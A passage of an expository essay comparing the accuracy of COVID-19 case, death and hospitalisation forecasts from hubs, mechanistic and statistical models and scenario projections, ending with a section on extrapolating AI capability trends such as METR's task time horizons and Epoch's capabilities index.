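People who die of COVID-19 usually do so several weeks after infection, and a positive test normally comes well before that. Reported cases therefore give advance notice of deaths. Suppose that 2% of people with a reported case die, always three weeks after the report:

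| Week | Two weeks ago | Last week | This week | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | 5,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Deaths to come | | | | 100 | 160 | 200 | ? |

If deaths follow cases by three weeks, a forecaster can calculate the next three weeks of deaths from cases that have already occurred, and only the fourth week depends on future cases. Real delays vary from person to person, and the share of cases that end in death changes with testing, treatment and vaccination, so the calculation is approximate. Demographers can similarly forecast the number of adults from children already born. A regression of deaths on earlier cases can use the delay without simulating transmission. Of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues scored, 24 used case counts, and the four that didn't included the baseline and the ensemble.

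Case forecasters had no such early signal. Internet searches, medical claims and online surveys had improved case forecasts only modestly, and wastewater measurements had given mixed results, according to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024). The paper evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts from the US hub, most of them for counties. For states and territories, only seven of 22 models beat the baseline, compared with about two-thirds of the models that forecast deaths. Most of the models' 95% ranges were too narrow, and accuracy was generally lower for small places than for large ones. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021, after its ranges had repeatedly missed the outcome during surges.

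In Europe, Sherratt and colleagues also found that the ensemble's performance on deaths held steady over all four weeks, while its performance on cases declined as the horizon grew. For horizons beyond two weeks, they advise users to put more weight on forecasts of deaths than of cases.

The delay also helps to explain when human judgement was useful. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) asked researchers and volunteers to forecast cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. Participants chose a probability distribution in a web application and adjusted its shape. Two weeks ahead, the average of their forecasts had 11% less error than the ensemble of submitted models for cases but 26% more for deaths.

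Nicolas Banholzer and colleagues suggest a reason for the result on cases in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*. People could account for restrictions that governments were introducing that week, whereas the models used only past data and often forecast too many cases at the peak. New restrictions affect deaths much later, and over a few weeks a model can estimate deaths from cases more systematically than a person can by eye. The study covered only two countries, so it is modest evidence about human forecasters in general.

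### Model types wave by wave

Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, compared types of model on forecasts of US cases four weeks ahead, from July 2020 to January 2022. They used a static baseline, which repeated the latest number of cases, and a linear baseline, which continued the change over the previous two weeks. About two-thirds of models failed to beat the static baseline, and about one-third failed to beat the linear one.

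In their 2022 preprint, Chharia and colleagues gave these shares the other way round, which cannot be right. The static baseline had a mean absolute percentage error of 48% and the linear one 54%, so any model with a larger error than the linear baseline must also have had a larger error than the static one.

The table shows mean absolute percentage errors in each wave, and how many models beat both baselines.

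| Period | Static baseline | Compartmental models | Machine-learning models | Models that beat both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to August 2020 | 31 | 31 | 32 | 4 |
| September 2020 to mid-February 2021 | 37 | 45 | 44 | 13 |
| Mid-February to late July 2021 | 74 | 63 | 63 | 32 |
| Late July 2021 to mid-January 2022 | 47 | 92 | 44 | 17 |

In the first three waves, compartmental and machine-learning models had almost the same average error. In the fourth, which included the Delta variant and the start of Omicron, the compartmental models' error was twice as large. Even then, six of the 17 models that beat both baselines were compartmental, so a few very poor forecasts may account for much of the average. (Chharia and colleagues describe these averages as covering only models that beat a baseline, but the figure of 92% shows that they must include others.)

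The best model was compartmental in the first wave and statistical in the fourth. Ensembles did worst in the first wave and best in the second and fourth. Chharia and colleagues conclude that no type of model was inherently superior, which fits their results, but several features of the study make it a weak test of small differences between types:

- The categories are debatable. They file the hub's baseline under ensembles, although it only repeats the latest number, and the transmission model Karlen-pypm under "other".
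- Some models made forecasts for only part of the period. The lowest overall error, 5%, belonged to a model that stopped after the second wave and never had to forecast a change of direction. Cramer and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but a plain average does not.
- A single runaway forecast can dominate a mean percentage error. Models that mixed compartments with machine learning had an average error of 1,421% in the third wave, even though four of them beat both baselines.

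Percentage errors also penalize forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low. A forecast of 100 cases when 50 occur has a 100% error, while a forecast of 50 when 100 occur has a 50% error. This probably helps explain the baseline's large error in the third wave, when cases fell steeply for much of the period.

### Renewal equations against time series

The hubs compared teams as well as methods, and a skilled team may do well with either kind of model. To separate the two, Banholzer and colleagues ran five models themselves on the same data. Two were mechanistic and used the renewal equation:

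I(t) = R(t) × [w(1)I(t − 1) + w(2)I(t − 2) + w(3)I(t − 3) + …]

Here I(t) is the expected number of new infections on day t, and R(t) is the reproduction number on that day. The weight w(j) is the share of a person's onward infections that happen j days after they were infected. The term in brackets is everyone's combined infectiousness on day t, and multiplying it by R(t) gives the expected number of new infections.

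For example, suppose people pass on 20% of their infections after one day, 50% after two and 30% after three. There were 100 new infections three days ago, 120 two days ago and 150 yesterday. The sum in brackets is 0.2 × 150 + 0.5 × 120 + 0.3 × 100 = 120. If the reproduction number is 1.5, there are 180 new infections today. Including those 180 in tomorrow's calculation gives about 220. A modeller who already knows the infection counts can instead estimate the reproduction number by dividing 180 by 120, which gives 1.5.

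The equation needs no compartments, but with suitable weights it gives the same results as an SEIR model. The first program, EpiEstim, estimates the reproduction number from the latest week of cases and assumes it stays the same over the forecast period. The second, EpiNow2, also models the delay between infection and reporting and the effect of weekends on case reports.

The other three models were statistical. SARIMA is an ARIMA model with a weekly pattern, and Prophet fits a trend whose slope can change at certain dates. A Gaussian process fits a flexible curve by assuming that days close together have similar values. All three used the logarithm of case counts, which follows a straight line when cases grow exponentially.

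Banholzer and colleagues tested models on six large US states: Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New York. For each week from March 2020 to March 2021, they gave every model the previous two months of cases and had it forecast the next two weeks. They scored each forecast's whole probability distribution on a logarithmic scale, so an error by a factor of two counted the same in a quiet week as in a surge.

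The Gaussian process had the best average score in all six states, and Prophet had the worst overall. Both are statistical models. SARIMA and the two mechanistic models had similar scores in between. Two weeks ahead, the Gaussian process's lead over SARIMA and EpiEstim could have been due to chance.

The researchers also tested how well each model predicted jumps of more than 25% in weekly cases. Each figure below is the percent chance that a model assigned a higher probability of a jump to a week that had one than to a week that didn't, and guessing would score 50.

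| Model | Type | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | Statistical | 82 | 78 |
| Gaussian process | Statistical | 79 | 74 |
| SARIMA | Statistical | 77 | 70 |
| EpiEstim | Mechanistic | 76 | 68 |
| EpiNow2 | Mechanistic | 73 | 66 |

Prophet had a poor average score but was the best at ranking weeks by their risk of a jump. A planner who mainly needs warning of a surge might therefore choose a different model than a planner who needs to know how many beds to staff.

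The equations help explain why knowledge of how infection spreads added so little to these forecasts. With a constant reproduction number, the renewal equation soon produces exponential growth or decline, which a statistical model can also project from recent data. In an SIR model, growth also slows as people become immune, but in the example city this made little difference for the first twenty days. Forecasting two weeks ahead with either kind of model requires guessing whether transmission is about to change.

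Banholzer and colleagues did not include a full compartmental model such as UMass-MechBayes, so their result does not conflict with its high rank in the hub. They also used case counts that included health departments' later corrections, and chose the best-scoring version of each model afterwards, although the choice of version made little difference. They still recommend mechanistic models for questions about vaccines or new variants.

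### Artificial outbreaks and AI-written models

Neighbouring states tend to have similar waves, so the hub's hundreds of thousands of forecasts cover far fewer independent epidemics. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee, 2026) instead tested how well 14 models forecast the number of people in hospital during 324 varied outbreaks, generated with an agent-based model. The outbreaks combined 81 versions of a respiratory disease with four patterns of movement, including sudden lockdowns.

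Béchade and colleagues found that, in simulated data, mechanistic models performed better relative to statistical ones at a fourteen-day horizon than at a seven-day one. This fits the idea that a mechanism becomes more useful further ahead, but the simulation followed rules of infection, which may have favoured models built on similar rules. On real COVID-19 data, the individual models did worse, and a median ensemble did best. The ensemble tended to have larger errors when its members disagreed more. Users can measure that disagreement on the day of the forecast to tell when to trust the ensemble less.

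Public forecasting has continued since the emergency. CDC's *Behind the Model* describes forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in late 2024, and FluSight, a similar influenza project that began in 2013. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting* that only six of 23 models beat the baseline for influenza admissions in the 2021–22 season, but 12 of 18 did the next season. The ensemble was again reliable, though not the best, ranking second in the first season and fifth in the second.

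In 2025 Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues at Google used the COVID-19 hub to test an AI system that writes scientific software (*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*). A language model writes a forecasting program, the system runs and scores it, and a search procedure picks promising versions for the language model to revise. The researchers also gave the system descriptions of existing hub models and had it write programs that combined two of them, in some cases a mechanistic model of transmission and a statistical model.

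Fourteen of the resulting programs scored better than the hub's ensemble on COVID-19 hospital admissions. Few individual models had beaten an ensemble over a whole season, and the result suggests that combining the two methods inside one program can work as well as combining separate forecasts. But the test was retrospective. The hub's teams had to submit forecasts each week using incomplete data, while researchers working afterwards can use corrected figures and compare many programs before reporting the best. Submitting the programs' forecasts to the hub each week, before the admissions occur, would remove both advantages.

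## COVID-19 forecasts months ahead and at turning points

Some decisions during the pandemic depended on conditions several months later. A company testing a vaccine, for example, had to choose places where the virus would still be spreading when the trial began. A mechanistic model adds little to a two-week forecast, because extending the current growth trend gives similar numbers. Over several months, growth slows as people become immune or change their behaviour, and a mechanistic model can represent both effects.

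### Up to twenty weeks ahead

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, looked for this advantage in 490,210 weekly-death forecasts from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The forecasts came from 61 models, covered 57 locations between April 2020 and March 2021, and reached up to 20 weeks ahead. The researchers used each team's documentation to sort the models by type. About half the hub's teams used compartmental models, about 38% used non-mechanistic ones (fitted curves, regressions and machine learning), and about 12% combined several models.

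They put compartmental models with state resetting in a separate group. A simulation that starts in March will have drifted from the real epidemic by October, and state resetting corrects its current values before projecting forward. Suppose 0.5% of infected people die and people stay infectious for ten days on average. Ten deaths a day then imply about 20,000 infectious people. If the simulation has 30,000 on that date, the modeller changes the figure to 20,000 and continues from there. Only 9% of the teams did anything like this.

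The table compares each type with a baseline that repeats the latest week's deaths. A figure of −16 means errors were typically 16% smaller than the baseline's for the same place and date. The percentages come from regression results in *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting*, the supplement to a conference version of the paper.

| Weeks ahead | Non-mechanistic | Compartmental, no resetting | Compartmental with resetting | Ensembles |
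|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +15 | +25 | +6 | +13 |
| 2 | +4 | +10 | −7 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −16 | −4 |
| 6 | −3 | −6 | −17 | +8 |
| 8 | +3 | −2 | −22 | |
| 10 | +11 | −6 | −16 | |
| 12 | +9 | −1 | −12 | |
| 14 | +16 | +8 | −14 | |

(The ensembles here are those of individual teams and exclude the hub's own.)

Non-mechanistic models did better than ordinary compartmental models for the first three weeks, about the same at four weeks, and worse from the fifth week on. They lost their lead mainly because they began to do worse than the baseline, which repeated last week's number. Ordinary compartmental models never beat the baseline by much, and at fourteen weeks they had 8% more error than it did. Only the models with state resetting beat the baseline at every horizon from two weeks onwards.

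Rahmandad and colleagues treat these results as hypotheses because they are correlations. About seven teams (9%) reset their models, and those teams may also have been more skilled in other ways. About half of all the models forecast no more than four weeks ahead, so the longer comparisons involve fewer and different teams. The regressions used about 81,000 forecasts at four weeks ahead and about 9,000 at fourteen. Model type explained no more than 2% of the variation in error that remained after allowing for place and date, so it was a poor guide to a model's accuracy.

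One of the best long-range models is labeled "IHME-CurveFit" in the data, although IHME had replaced its bell curve with a hybrid SEIR model in May 2020. A reader going by the label could credit curve-fitting with forecasts that came from the SEIR model. Rahmandad and colleagues avoided this by classifying each team by its latest method, but as a result, any forecasts IHME submitted from the bell curve in April also count as mechanistic.

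The supplement examines in more detail the three models that did best at long range, including IHME's and Youyang Gu's. Most compartmental models carried forward their latest estimate of the reproduction number. Gu instead used states' published reopening plans and assumed the reproduction number would settle at about 1. IHME's model assumed that a state would bring back social distancing if forecast deaths passed 8 per million people a day. Both modelling teams made explicit assumptions about what people and governments would do next.

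### Adding a response to deaths

To test whether such assumptions mattered, Rahmandad and colleagues built a deliberately simple model called SEIRb, where the "b" stands for behaviour. It has the usual four compartments and no vaccines, variants, age groups or travel. Its infection rate depends on recent deaths, and each simulated day goes through these steps:

1. A fixed share of the people who stop being infectious die, which gives the daily death rate f.
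2. The risk that people perceive, P, moves towards f with a delay: dP/dt = (f − P)/τ. The delay τ has one value when deaths are rising and another when they are falling, because people may take precautions faster than they give them up.
3. Perceived risk lowers the infection rate: β = β₀ × w / (1 + αP)^k. Here β₀ is the infection rate when nobody is worried, w is an adjustment for the weather, and α and k determine how strongly people respond.
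4. The new infection rate determines the next infections, and some of those lead to deaths weeks later.

In the example city used earlier, the infection rate was 0.5 a day and the recovery rate 0.25. Suppose that w and k are 1 and α is 0.5, with P measured in deaths per million people a day. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the model gives these values:

| Perceived deaths per million a day | Infection rate | Reproduction number |
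|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

People become more careful when deaths stay above 2 per million a day, which shrinks the epidemic, and relax when deaths stay below that level, which lets it grow. The reproduction number therefore keeps returning to about 1, but delays make it overshoot, which produces waves. An SIR model with constant contacts has one wave, which ends only when enough people are immune.

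This mechanism may also explain why the baseline was so hard to beat. When the reproduction number is 1, next month's deaths are about the same as this month's, which is what the baseline predicts. Repeating last week's number therefore amounted to a fairly good assumption about behaviour.

Rahmandad and colleagues fitted SEIRb separately to 53 states and territories on 46 dates between May 2020 and March 2021, using only data available by each date. From each date, they forecast deaths up to 20 weeks ahead. They then removed one feature at a time from the model and repeated the forecasts.

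Removing the response to deaths worsened the forecasts most. Without it, the model was essentially a seasonal SEIR model, and it did clearly worse than the median of all the models' forecasts and worse than most individual models. Removing state resetting made forecasts notably worse at short horizons but made no difference beyond eight weeks. Removing the weather adjustment also increased the error, especially at longer horizons. The full model ranked in the top ten at short horizons and second beyond five weeks. It beat the baseline at horizons up to 20 weeks, although the best models' lead over the baseline stopped growing after about 12 weeks.

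The two studies had different results for state resetting. In the first, models that reset their states had errors 12% to 22% smaller than the baseline's at eight to fourteen weeks, but in the second, resetting had no benefit that far ahead. So resetting probably does not explain why the models that used it did better at long range. A better explanation is that some of them, including IHME's, also had sensible assumptions about future behaviour.

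SEIRb's designers also knew when they built it that the American epidemic had come in waves, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their choices without their noticing. The test ended before the Delta variant and mass vaccination changed the course of deaths, and the states' epidemics were closely related, so a model that happened to get the autumn 2020 wave right would look good in almost every state. The study is still the most direct evidence from the pandemic on why some mechanistic models did better at long range. It suggests that a model had to simulate both infection and how people respond to it.

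The evidence on turning points is weaker. The supplement splits the hub's forecasts by whether deaths changed direction between the forecast date and the target date. Every type of model did worse when deaths changed direction. In those cases, the advantage of compartmental over non-mechanistic models grew faster with the horizon, but the supplement calls this evidence "at best indicative". It reports no strong sign that models with behavioural feedback were distinctly better at forecasting past turning points. That is disappointing, because this feedback makes deaths turn around in SEIRb. The feedback may have helped mainly by keeping forecasts from growing unchecked, with less effect on the timing of the turn.

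### Total deaths and the dates of peaks

In *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested longer forecasts outside the United States. They screened 386 models and kept the seven that covered at least five countries and had published dated copies of past forecasts. Six simulated transmission in some form, and the seventh, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, extended a changing growth rate.

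For forecasts released in October 2020, the median absolute percentage error in total deaths rose from 1.0% after one week to 26.9% after twelve. At twelve weeks the best models, from the University of Southern California and IHME, had errors of 23.7% and 24.6%. Members of IHME's forecasting team calculated these errors, but they published their code so that others could check the results.

Friedman and colleagues call this performance surprisingly good. But as with IHME's forecast of May 2020, the error looks smaller as a share of total deaths than as a share of the deaths still to come. The study also included no naive baseline among its seven models, so it can't show how much simulating transmission improved the forecasts.

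Some transmission models forecast far too many deaths. Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2020), in a preprint of the same study, report that July 2020 forecasts from Imperial College London's global model were typically 48% too high after six weeks. After twelve weeks, the model's median absolute percentage error was 99%, compared with 24% for IHME's. Imperial's main scenario assumed that people's movements and government restrictions would not change. The IHME team scored it as a forecast because they took each group's baseline scenario to be its best estimate.

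Friedman and colleagues think such overestimates are probably due to missing behavioural feedback. Economists commonly include this feedback in their analyses, but few of the epidemic models included it.

In the autumn of 2020, many models also forecast too few deaths because they left out seasonal effects. They projected flat or falling deaths for the winter, but deaths surged across much of the Northern Hemisphere. The October models' six-week forecasts had a median error of 30% in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, compared with 11% in high-income countries.

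The study also measured how well models predicted the date of peak daily deaths. Forecasts made one week before the peak typically missed the date by 8 days, and those made eight weeks before missed it by 29. Always guessing that the peak was today would have produced errors of 7 to 13 days at one week and about 59 days at eight weeks. Compared with that guess, the models had some skill at predicting distant peaks but almost none at predicting imminent ones. Experience helped only a little, since the typical error fell from 19 days for first peaks to 16 for later ones.

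### Why a slowdown doesn't guarantee a peak

The fit to Spanish data described earlier, in which lockdown stopped the epidemic under only 26% of the plausible parameter values, helps to explain why peaks are so hard to date. In the model of Castro and colleagues, susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, for example because they have essential jobs or stop complying. The share who are not confined eventually settles at p/(p + q). The epidemic shrinks only if

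β × p/(p + q) < the rate at which infected people recover or die

The central estimates for Spain were 0.425 a day for β, 0.062 for q, 0.007 for p, and 0.021 for recovery and death combined. With these values, 10% of people remain unconfined and the infection rate is 0.043 a day, about twice the rate of recovery and death, so the epidemic keeps growing. If p were 0.002 instead, only 3% would remain unconfined, the infection rate would be 0.013, and the epidemic would peak after about 62 days.

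Both versions slow down sharply after the lockdown begins, because the unconfined share takes weeks to fall to its final level. Castro and colleagues had 18 days of lockdown data, and at that point the number of people infected differs by only 8% between the two versions. After 100 days, one epidemic is eight times as large as the other, and the smaller one has been shrinking for more than a month. (These figures ignore immunity, as the paper's approximation does.) A slowdown in growth therefore doesn't show that a peak is coming, but a forecaster who fits a bell curve or a logistic curve assumes that one is.

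Spain's government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the last data point in the fit, and active cases peaked around 18 April. The later course of the epidemic depended on this closure, which the model did not include. The peak therefore does not refute the estimate of 26%, which was for the earlier restrictions.

The rest of the epidemic remained unpredictable after the peak. When Castro and colleagues refitted the model to data up to 18 April, the ranges looked narrower, but reported cases moved away from the most likely forecast within about two weeks. With three more weeks of data, the model's estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months, centred on the end of October 2020. By late October Spain was in a second wave, with thousands of new cases a day.

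Rahmandad and colleagues cite the paper by Castro and colleagues as an example of the view that long-range epidemic forecasts must fail. They reply that whether a forecast fails depends on the baseline it has to beat, and that the best models still beat the baseline 20 weeks ahead. This is compatible with the finding by Castro and colleagues that nobody can reliably date a peak from early data, especially when control measures are only just strong enough or only just too weak, because a model may still give a better estimate than last week's number. Behavioural feedback, which the model of Castro and colleagues leaves out, also narrows the range of likely outcomes, since people become more careful when an epidemic grows too large.

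### Too many patients in Austin

Austin used forecasts from the University of Texas to decide when to tighten and relax restrictions. The forecasts came from a compartmental model that used mobile-phone data to estimate how much people were mixing, and the university updated them on 246 dates between August 2020 and April 2022. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024) compared the forecasts with the actual numbers of hospital patients, intensive-care patients and deaths.

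The model usually forecast too many hospital and intensive-care patients, and the bias grew with the forecast horizon, which extended to 20 days. The bias was worse during surges. In one comparison, the error in hospital patients averaged 126 higher when numbers were rising than when they were falling. The bias for deaths was weaker.

Sudhakar and colleagues defined a surge by the average daily change over the previous 14 days, which a forecaster can calculate on the day of the forecast. The Texas team could therefore have predicted part of its error and corrected for it. Any group that keeps its past forecasts can check its errors in the same way.

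The paper goes much further than this and concludes that all models built from such differential equations share the bias. It attributes the bias to assumptions such as even mixing and a closed population, but it does not test whether changing them would reduce the error, and it scores no other model. A statistical model that extends a rising trend will also forecast too many patients when a surge is about to end. In Chharia and colleagues' study of national case forecasts, extending the recent trend gave larger errors than repeating the latest number. The bias may come from carrying forward the current rate of spread, which mechanistic and statistical models both often do.

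The Texas team had identified a similar weakness in its own forecasts. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* reports that the team's 95% ranges did not contain 95% of later outcomes, and attributes much of the uncertainty to unreliable data and to changes in behaviour and policy that the team could not anticipate. The team plotted 100 separate simulated futures on its public dashboard to show readers how different the outcomes might be.

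### Omicron in Britain and South Africa

The Omicron variant caused a surge in South Africa in November 2021, a few weeks before it caused one in Britain. British forecasters could therefore either simulate Omicron's spread through their own population or extrapolate from South Africa, where it had already peaked. *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling* (Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell, 2024) compares the two approaches.

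The British government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) relied on mechanistic models from two universities. In mid-December, SAGE projected that deaths in England would peak at 600 to 6,000 a day if restrictions stayed as they were. The government did not change the restrictions, and deaths peaked at 202 a day.

Streicher had posted a much simpler estimate on Twitter that month. He took the peak in deaths in Gauteng, South Africa's most densely populated province, and scaled it up, including a factor of 2.4 for unrecorded deaths there. This gave a worst case of 350 deaths a day for the United Kingdom, or about 295 for England. His estimate was 46% too high, while the bottom of SAGE's range was three times too high.

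Past hospital data also pointed to fewer deaths. In England, deaths had fallen from 43% of hospital admissions in the first wave to 32% with the Alpha variant and 16% with Delta. According to Streicher and colleagues, the top of SAGE's range for Omicron implied 60%. The Omicron figure was 9% in South Africa and turned out to be 10% in England. SAGE had noted early signs of shorter hospital stays in South Africa but said differences in age, vaccination and health care made it unclear whether Britain would see the same.

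Streicher and colleagues conclude that SAGE relied too heavily on mechanistic models and should have used simpler descriptive ones alongside them. Using both is good advice, but this episode is limited evidence against mechanistic models. Severity was an input to the British models, so a compartmental model using South Africa's figure would have projected far fewer deaths. Streicher and colleagues are also scoring their own forecast, one of many in circulation, and a single success could be luck. In March 2020, IHME had also extrapolated from a place further along in its epidemic, Wuhan, and that made its American forecasts much too low.

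They give a second example from July 2021, when England was about to lift most of its remaining restrictions. SAGE projected a peak of between 100 and 10,000 hospital admissions a day, a range so wide that it was of little use for planning beds. The actual peak was about 1,000. For the first few weeks, SAGE's range was narrow, but actual admissions were above it. A descriptive model fitted to recent admissions might have revealed this early error, although it could not have shown what lifting the restrictions would do.

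South Africa's modelling consortium changed its methods after its early forecasts proved inaccurate. It made no model-based projections for the second wave and instead developed indicators to detect and monitor it. By the third wave it was using descriptive models for short-term forecasts and mechanistic models for longer projections. Streicher and colleagues credit this combination for the consortium's success with Omicron, when South Africa kept its existing restrictions and avoided tightening them unnecessarily, which would have caused hardship for many very poor people.

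The paper also presents evidence that people change their behaviour before governments order them to. It applies EpiNow2, the renewal-equation program described earlier, to London's reported cases up to 20 March 2020, and the result suggests that the reproduction number was already below 1 before the lockdown of 23 March. Case counts from that month are unreliable because Britain had just stopped testing most people with mild symptoms, but later studies of deaths and hospital data reached a similar conclusion. If this conclusion is right, Report 9's assumption that behaviour would not change had failed within days of publication, before the lockdown.

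### Scoring scenarios

SAGE's figures were scenario projections, and Streicher and colleagues argue that such a projection becomes a forecast once its scenario comes true. But a scenario usually specifies only a few conditions. With England's restrictions unchanged in December 2021, people could still decide to see fewer friends before Christmas, which would make the projection too high even if the model was right about everything else.

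The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub had many teams work from the same written assumptions to try to make long-range projections easier to check. It began in December 2020, as the first vaccines arrived. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, the hub had completed 16 rounds of projections reaching 3 to 24 months ahead. Rounds usually varied two conditions, such as how many people would be vaccinated, how fast immunity would fade, or whether a new variant would spread. Vaccination featured in 11 rounds.

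With two conditions at two levels each, a round has four scenarios:

| | Variant spreads slowly | Variant spreads fast |
|---|---|---|
| High vaccination | A | B |
| Low vaccination | C | D |

If vaccination turns out high and the variant spreads fast, an evaluator can score the projections for scenario B and ignore the other three. But if something happens that none of the four scenarios allowed for, such as the arrival of a different variant, all four are wrong about an important condition, and a large error may not reflect the quality of the models.

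*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed nearly 1.8 million national and state projections, separating the validity of the scenarios from the performance of the models. On average, the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks before an unanticipated variant invalidated key assumptions. While the assumptions held, the hub's ensemble was more reliable than any single model, and its ranges contained roughly the intended share of outcomes.

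The Scenario Modeling Hub's ensemble averaged the models' probabilities, whereas the Forecast Hub's used a median. Suppose one model forecasts about 1,000 hospital admissions a week and another forecasts about 5,000, both with narrow ranges. Averaging the two ranges gives a forecast of around 3,000, which is unlikely under either model. Averaging the probabilities gives roughly equal chances to something near 1,000 and something near 5,000. This produces wider ranges when models disagree, which is appropriate for forecasts made months ahead.

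Scoring only the weeks in which the assumptions held is a fair test of the models, but it overstates how far a planner could rely on them. A planner reading a July projection in January does not know whether a new variant will arrive in May. For planning, 22 weeks is the more sobering result, because some of the projections ran for a year or two.

A government choosing between high and low vaccination mainly wants to know how many admissions the extra vaccinations would prevent, which is the difference between two scenarios. Friedman and colleagues point out that an error in this difference matters more for such decisions than an error in the main forecast, and is extremely hard to measure. If models project 42,000 admissions under scenario B and 90,000 under scenario D, and B comes true with 40,000, the projection for B was close. But the projected difference of 48,000 can't be checked directly,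 because nobody can observe how many admissions there would have been under D.

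## Trend-based and model-based forecasts of AI, and their results so far

Most trend-based forecasts of AI extrapolate from test results, while model-based forecasts simulate AI research or the wider economy. The best-known forecasts date from 2025 and 2026, so few can be compared with outcomes yet, and most of the outcomes available are test results.

### The length of tasks that AI can do

The most widely used trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. The trend tracks the task time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An AI model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take skilled people an hour, however long the model itself takes.

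METR calculates the trend in four steps:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks while METR times them. The average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean) is the task's length. The first version used 170 tasks, from one second to thirty hours long.
2. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores the results.
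3. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures: chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))). Here t is the task's length, h the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
4. METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon.

For example, if h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, the model succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. The logistic curve describes one model's results at one time, so it doesn't imply that progress will level off. The trend over time is exponential.

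Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but grew at about the same rate.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

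### Extrapolating to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long. In METR's January table, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. A work-month is 10,020 minutes, or 31 times as long, so reaching it from there would take just under five doublings.

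| Models used for the growth rate | Days per doubling | Days to reach 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released since 2024 | 88.6 | 440 | February 2027 |
| Released since 2023 | 130.8 | 650 | September 2027 |
| Released since 2019 | 196.5 | 976 | July 2028 |

The choice of base period moves the date by 17 months, and it also mattered in forecasts for fast-growing counties. The starting value matters less. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 170 to 729 minutes, and on the fastest trend, starting from those limits gives dates of April 2027 and October 2026. In March 2026 METR corrected its fitting procedure, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. At the same growth rate, a 20% lower starting value would delay the dates by one to two months.

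These dates are for 50% success. Reaching 80% would take another six to eight months on the fastest trend, if the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation put the most likely date in mid-2029, or around 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. They warned that their range left out the sources of most of their uncertainty, which were future changes in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real work. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to a work-year of 2,000 hours. Its ranges reflect only how the result varies with the choice of AI models in the fit.

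Two reanalyses suggest that the growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but an error in task times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, and the public data cannot rule this out.

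Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are similarly hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easy range in 2023 and 2024, which probably made growth look faster in those years. The easy range can't explain the more recent growth, which happened above it. The horizon rose from one hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months.

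### Epoch's capabilities index

METR's trend covers mainly software tasks. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines 41 tests of AI, called benchmarks, into its Epoch Capabilities Index. AI models soon score close to 100% on most benchmarks, after which the benchmark can no longer show progress, so Epoch needs a way to link old benchmarks to new ones. The method comes from educational testing, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes it in detail. In simplified form,

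score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the AI model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. When C equals D, the score is 50%.

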